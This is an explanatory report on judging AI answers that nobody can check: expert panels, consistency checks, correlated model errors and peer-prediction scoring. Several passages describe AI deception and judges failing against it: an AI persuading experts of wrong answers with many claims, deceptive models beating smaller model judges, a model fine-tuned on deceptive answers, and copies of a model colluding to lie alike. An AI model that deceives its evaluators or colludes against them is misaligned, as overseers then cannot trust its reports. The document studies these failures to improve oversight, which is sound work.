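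Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up. The number of checkable claims, whether or not they were true, best predicted persuasion. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation.

The participants were members of the public giving opinions on policy questions, which have no answer key, so the effect on a physicist checking a calculation could be much smaller. But knowing more about the issue gave only modest protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points at the 75th.

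Persuasion would undermine adjudication in particular. In the earlier example, the panel was right and the imitator wrong on 80 of their 100 disagreements. If the imitator's arguments persuaded the adjudicators in half of those 80 cases, its score would rise from 92% to 96%, the same score the accurate method gets from adjudicators who make no mistakes.

The simplest protection is to hide the AI's arguments. Experts answer the question themselves, and developers compare the answers. This prevents persuasion, but it also keeps experts from seeing a good argument that would have corrected them. A compromise is to reveal information in stages and record the experts' verdicts after each one:

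1. The experts answer without seeing any AI output.
2. Those who disagree with the method see its answer, without any argument, and check their own work.
3. If they still disagree, they read a case for each answer, with both cases equally long and no indication of which came from the AI.

A change of mind at the second stage is fairly trustworthy, because the expert has found the mistake without the AI's help. At the third stage, developers can ask the expert to name the error that changed their mind. An expert who can't name one may have been overwhelmed by the number of claims.

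Limiting argument length should help somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters still moved opinion by nearly 10 points. Labeling the text as AI-written may not help much, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite did not find that such labels made messages less persuasive.

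Developers can measure how easily an AI can persuade their panel of something false by including some questions with known answers and having an AI argue for a wrong answer. If a quarter of the experts who were right at first change their minds, the panel's other third-stage verdicts deserve little trust. A stronger model may still persuade a panel that passes this test, so developers would have to repeat it with each new model.

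### Mistakes that every expert makes

A larger panel removes only the errors its members don't share. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of seven will be right about 97% of the time. That would be enough to rank the accurate method above the imitator.

But suppose the whole profession is wrong about 10% of the questions, and each expert is right about 89% of the rest. Each expert is still 80% accurate overall, but the majority of seven is now right only about 90% of the time, and adding more experts cannot raise its accuracy above 90%. The adjudicators come from the same profession, so they will confirm the shared mistakes, and a method that answers those questions correctly will be marked wrong.

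Before November 2026, for example, a panel of computer scientists might have marked a model wrong for doubting that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. A proof has since shown that belief to be false, but a panel's mistake about a safety argument may never be discovered.

Developers could include experts from other disciplines or schools of thought on a panel, since they may not share a profession's assumptions. However, outsiders make mistakes that specialists would avoid. When the two groups disagree, developers still need someone to decide who is right.

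It also matters whether the experts have had a chance to learn from their errors. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. People who assess arguments about the safety of very advanced AI have had little such feedback, so it is hard to tell how accurate they are or even who the best experts are.

When no expert can solve a task, a panel may still be able to check a solution, as mathematicians often do with proofs they could not have found themselves. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unsolved questions of this kind, from parts of mathematics and theoretical physics where evaluators can check an answer. It warns, however, that the evaluators may share errors, and that their agreement doesn't show how often they accept a wrong solution or reject a right one.

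If the experts can't follow the solution either, their verdict may be worse than none. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that language models used as judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Human experts may not fail in the same way, but if they did, they would favor wrong answers over right ones, and developers with no other source of answers would not notice.

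## Agreement between answers, methods and models

When no event, proof or expert can settle a question, developers can still compare answers with one another. They can look for contradictions in one model's answers, compare the answers that several methods or models give to the same questions, or reward each model for answers that help predict other models' answers. These comparisons need no gold labels, so developers can make them on the uncheckable task itself.

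### Contradictions in one model's answers

A contradiction proves a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general test on this idea. The tester finds questions with a known relation P, and works out a relation Q that their correct answers must then satisfy:

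P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The xᵢ are the questions and the yᵢ are their correct answers, which may be unknown. In the example, P is the fact that a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage. Q requires the probability of surviving to be at least as high as the probability of winning. If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

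Chess engines play far better than people, so nobody can reliably check how an engine rates a single position. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change the game, but Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then lowered it to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

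A beginner can recognize such blunders, but they take effort to find. Letting Leela search eight times as far made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. A program that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

The language models of 2023 gave inconsistent answers much more often. For 10.9% of events, GPT-4's probabilities that the event would and would not happen added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Its forecasts for different wordings of the same question differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases.

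The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. It refused bail to 78 who would have received it if their criminal records had been worse. Lawyers may disagree about whether a defendant deserves bail, but hardly anyone thinks that an extra crime should help the defendant get it. The test can therefore find errors even in judgements that have no agreed right answer, which is an advantage over forecasts and proofs.

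### Whether consistent models are more accurate

A model can be perfectly consistent and wrong, but consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on forecasting questions whose outcomes they knew. They measured an inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability r, the guaranteed profit is

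V = −2 log[√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r)]

This is zero when p + r = 1. It is about 0.010 for p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, and about 0.057 for p = 0.89 and r = 0.01. Both sums miss 1 by 0.1, but the second value is larger because a given error matters more when the forecasts are close to certainty.

The researchers used ten checks of this kind on a range of models and prompts. Combined inconsistency across all ten correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. Some of this correlation only reflects that better models are better at most things. The models' error rate on a general knowledge exam also predicted their Brier scores, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions.

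The individual checks varied widely in how strongly they correlated with the Brier score. One check, which compares the probability that A and B both happen with the probability of A times the probability of B given A, had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models tended to forecast slightly worse.

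A forecaster can pass some consistency checks without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten, including the one on opposites. It fails the check on A and B because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had correlations of 0.63 to 0.75 with the Brier score, while none of the other seven exceeded 0.54. Developers who want consistency to indicate accuracy should probably prefer checks that an ignorant but cautious model would fail.

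The relationship between consistency and accuracy also weakens when someone optimizes for consistency. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one type of contradiction. The new forecasts did better on the targeted check but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Similarly, when Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

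Label-free methods optimize for consistency. ICM repairs violations of its consistency rules, and the CCS loss penalizes a model when the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. Passing those same checks is therefore little evidence that a model's answers are correct. Developers could keep some rules out of training and use them as tests, for instance by training on negations and testing on implications.

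Checking implications can also reveal when a method has swapped "true" and "false". For someone who lives in Lyon, the correct labels for "she lives in Paris" and "she lives in France" are False and True. Reversing both gives True and False, which is impossible because Paris is in France, whereas reversing the labels of a claim and its negation creates no contradiction. A human simulator would pass both tests if the opinions it reports are coherent.

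### When two methods agree

Developers can also run two methods on the same questions and trust the answers on which the methods agree. Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the methods rarely make the same mistakes. The table shows two pairs of methods answering yes-or-no questions. All four methods are 80% accurate, but the two in the second pair make the same mistake on 15% of the questions.

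| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| Only one right | 32% | 10% |
| Agreement | 68% | 90% |
| Accuracy where they agree | 94% | 83% |

The second pair agrees much more often, but its agreement is less trustworthy. Without gold labels, a developer would see only the agreement rates and might well prefer the second pair.

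The agreement rate between two methods limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on a share d of the questions, their average error rate is at least d/2. But it can be as high as 1 − d/2, because both might be wrong wherever they agree. Two methods that agree on 90% of the questions could therefore have an average accuracy anywhere between 5% and 95%.

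### Estimating accuracy without gold labels

With three or more methods, statisticians who assume that the methods err independently can estimate each method's accuracy and the probability that each answer is right. The classic technique is from a 1979 paper by Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each method departs from it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the methods that seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

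A simple case shows why this can work. For each judge i, let aᵢ be twice the accuracy minus 1, so that a perfect judge has a value of 1 and a guessing one has 0. Assume that every judge is equally accurate on true and false claims, and that the errors are independent. Judges i and j then agree on a share (1 + aᵢaⱼ)/2 of the questions, so their agreement rate reveals the product aᵢaⱼ. Three judges give three products, and

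a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃)

If the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of the questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, then the products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

But a₁ could also be −0.8, which would make the judges 10%, 20% and 30% accurate. If every judge reverses every answer, all the agreement rates stay the same. To choose between the two solutions, developers have to assume that the judges mostly do better than chance, or use a few gold labels. The assumption is safe for school arithmetic but less safe for questions that people systematically get wrong, if the judges learned from what people wrote.

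The errors also have to be conditionally independent. Among questions with the same right answer, one judge being wrong must not make another more or less likely to be wrong. Suppose three methods are each 80% accurate and every pair has the shared errors in the table above. They agree on 90% of the questions, each product is 0.8, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 95% for each method.

More data may not expose the problem. Suppose three methods all report expert opinion, each misreporting it at random on 5% of the questions, and the experts are right 80% of the time. Each method is then 77% accurate, but the formula again gives 95%. These reporting errors are independent, so however many answers developers collect, they fit the statistical model perfectly, with expert opinion in place of the truth.

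### How often models make the same mistakes

Two methods applied to the same model can both recover its false beliefs, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are true. It is also weak evidence that elicitation succeeded, since both methods may have picked up the same salient feature. This is one reason combining many probes of one model did not work reliably for Canavan and colleagues. Using different models looks more promising, but their errors are far from independent.

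Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so researchers need a measure that allows for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. In the earlier table, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, for the pair with shared errors and zero for the independent pair. The version for multiple-choice questions counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account. It also requires gold labels, because expected agreement depends on accuracy.

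One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so base models may be somewhat more useful for independent checks.

The researchers also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges still showed some preference for similar models after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

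Shared mistakes can make a majority vote of models less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, with four options each. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

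Manrique and colleagues found that a majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%. They conclude that voting doesn't help, but that depends on which model developers would use instead. Developers need gold labels to find out which model is best, so a vote may be a sensible choice on a task they can't check. Labels also help in combining answers. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a system on labelled questions to decide which of three small models to believe, and it beat a majority vote by 8.1 points.

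Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between the two. The models' confidence may not help identify shared mistakes. In a very small test described in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two developers were all wrong on 6 of 46 hard science questions. When models from both developers gave the same wrong answer, they mostly did so with high confidence.

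Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the cost of shared errors as a number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The study's ten judges, five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors when judging which of two replies was better. Together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. For three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. These models were 91–93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

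Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the gold labels, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Suppose three judges are each 95% accurate with independent errors, but 3% of the gold labels are wrong. Each judge will appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for the small models. But those models were right only about 63% of the time, so wrong labels caused a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

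The average correlation can also hide errors shared by some of the judges. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the gold labels of selected items so that the judges most easily swayed by the order of the two replies would tend to be wrong together. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation across all ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The judges then appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent judges, up from 3.4, even though their majority decisions had become less reliable.

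### Why the form of the answer matters

Models that share misconceptions can still be useful to compare if their wrong answers tend to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, calculates how often M models will all give the same wrong answer. The calculation uses their average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a model, when wrong, picks the most tempting wrong answer:

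sᴹ × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

With three models, an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733 = 0.088. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and all three models will be wrong on 8.8% of the questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 0.8%. Ten models will all be wrong on 3.4% of the questions, compared with about one in ten million if their errors were independent. But if wrong answers are scattered, with s at 0.3, three models will agree on a wrong answer only 0.24% of the time.

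Liu's measurements with a panel of four models from different developers fit this pattern. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. They all gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA questions and on 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The panel's accuracy on GPQA was 37%, which is surprisingly low for a test that is now too easy for leading models, so the exact figures may depend on how Liu ran the models.

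In mathematics, agreement between models was a good guide to correctness. One model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 AIME problems. Its most common answer was right on 37% of the problems, while the candidate that matched a panel of different models was right on 57%. No selection method could have done better, because the remaining problems had no correct candidate.

As with expert panels, these results are a reason to ask for a specific quantity instead of a true-or-false label. However, developers need values for a, ρ and s to use the formula, and Liu measured these with gold labels. Values measured on checkable questions may not hold for uncheckable ones.

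### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction uses agreement as an incentive. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them, and Qiu and colleagues adapted it to language models. Several participants answer a question. A separate model, called the expert, then predicts one participant's answer twice, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant scores well if seeing its answer improved the prediction. Participant s's total score is

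S(s) = Σₜ Σⱼ [log pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log pⱼ(Aₜ)]

Here Aₛ is participant s's answer, Aₜ is the answer that expert j is predicting, and pⱼ is the probability that the expert gives Aₜ. If seeing Aₛ raises this probability from 20% to 60%, participant s gains log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, participant s loses log 2, or about 0.7.

The score resembles ICM's mutual predictability, but it subtracts how well the expert could predict the answer without help. If every participant always answers "True", the expert can already predict the answers, so everyone scores zero, whereas mutual predictability alone favours such uniform labels.

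Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The theorem assumes that each participant has a personal answer to the question, and that all participants and experts share beliefs about how those answers are related.

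The proof relies on the fact that, in equilibrium, a participant's average score measures how much information its answer carries about the others' answers. Distorting an answer can't add information to it, so lying can't raise the score. A second theorem drops the assumption of identical beliefs and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts with beliefs drawn from the same population.

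However, other equilibria may score just as well. If every participant swaps "True" and "False", each answer carries as much information about the others as before, so the scores don't change. The accuracy estimates above have the same ambiguity.

Human opinion is a greater problem, because the theorem compares an honest answer only with distortions of that answer. A model might also know what people would say and report that instead. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and two models judge them with 80% accuracy and independent errors. Their honest answers agree 68% of the time, which gives each model an average score of about 0.07 per claim. If both report human opinion and agree 90% of the time, each scores about 0.37. Neither could gain by being the only one to switch to honest answers, because those would predict the other model's reports less well.

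Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters.

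A small expert even seemed to help, since the participants' scores separated honest from deceptive answers more clearly when the participants were much larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and must rely on what it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

Predicting whether an answer was correct was harder. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.04 with a 3-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with gold labels, so developers would again have to assume that the choice carries over to questions they can't check.

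The correlation between score and accuracy also varied widely by subject. When the researchers averaged results by topic, it was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore worked well in mathematics, where developers have other ways to check answers. There is less reason to trust it in subjects that depend on judgement, where it is most needed.

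**Collusion.** In the training experiment, three of the four participants that supplied the answers were honest. When the researchers varied this number with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher if they were in the majority, and deceptive ones scored higher if they made up half or more of the group. A much smaller expert was more robust to deceptive participants, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

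The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a participant that lies alone. Copies of one model could easily lie in the same way without communicating, since they have the same training. Different models might also do this if their training rewarded the same pleasing falsehoods. The researchers describe guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

### Mistakes that every source shares

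These comparisons cannot reveal a mistake that all the answers share. Disagreement is more informative because it identifies questions on which at least one source is wrong. Developers can send those questions to experts first, along with a sample of the questions on which the sources agree.

Requiring more sources to agree doesn't always make the answers more trustworthy. Suppose every model is wrong on the same 10% of yes-or-no questions, and each makes independent errors on 20% of the rest. The table shows how often a unanimous answer would be right.

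| Number of models | Accuracy when unanimous |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 72% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 49% |

With ten models, at least one usually gets an ordinary question wrong, so the answers to that question aren't unanimous. The models still agree on the questions they all get wrong, so these make up about half of the unanimous answers. A majority vote wouldn't exclude an ordinary question because of one model's error, but it would still accept the mistakes that all the models share.

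More varied models would help if they made different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between strong and weak models, and adding five weak judges to six strong ones doubled the amount of independent evidence. But this mixed group's vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different developers. On questions beyond human ability, weak models may make different errors from strong ones but add few correct answers.

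Shared training data is a more basic limit, since most models learn from much of the same public writing. Before October 2026, for example, a dozen models might all have answered that n log n was the best possible speed for multiplying integers, and an estimate based on their agreement would have rated them highly accurate.
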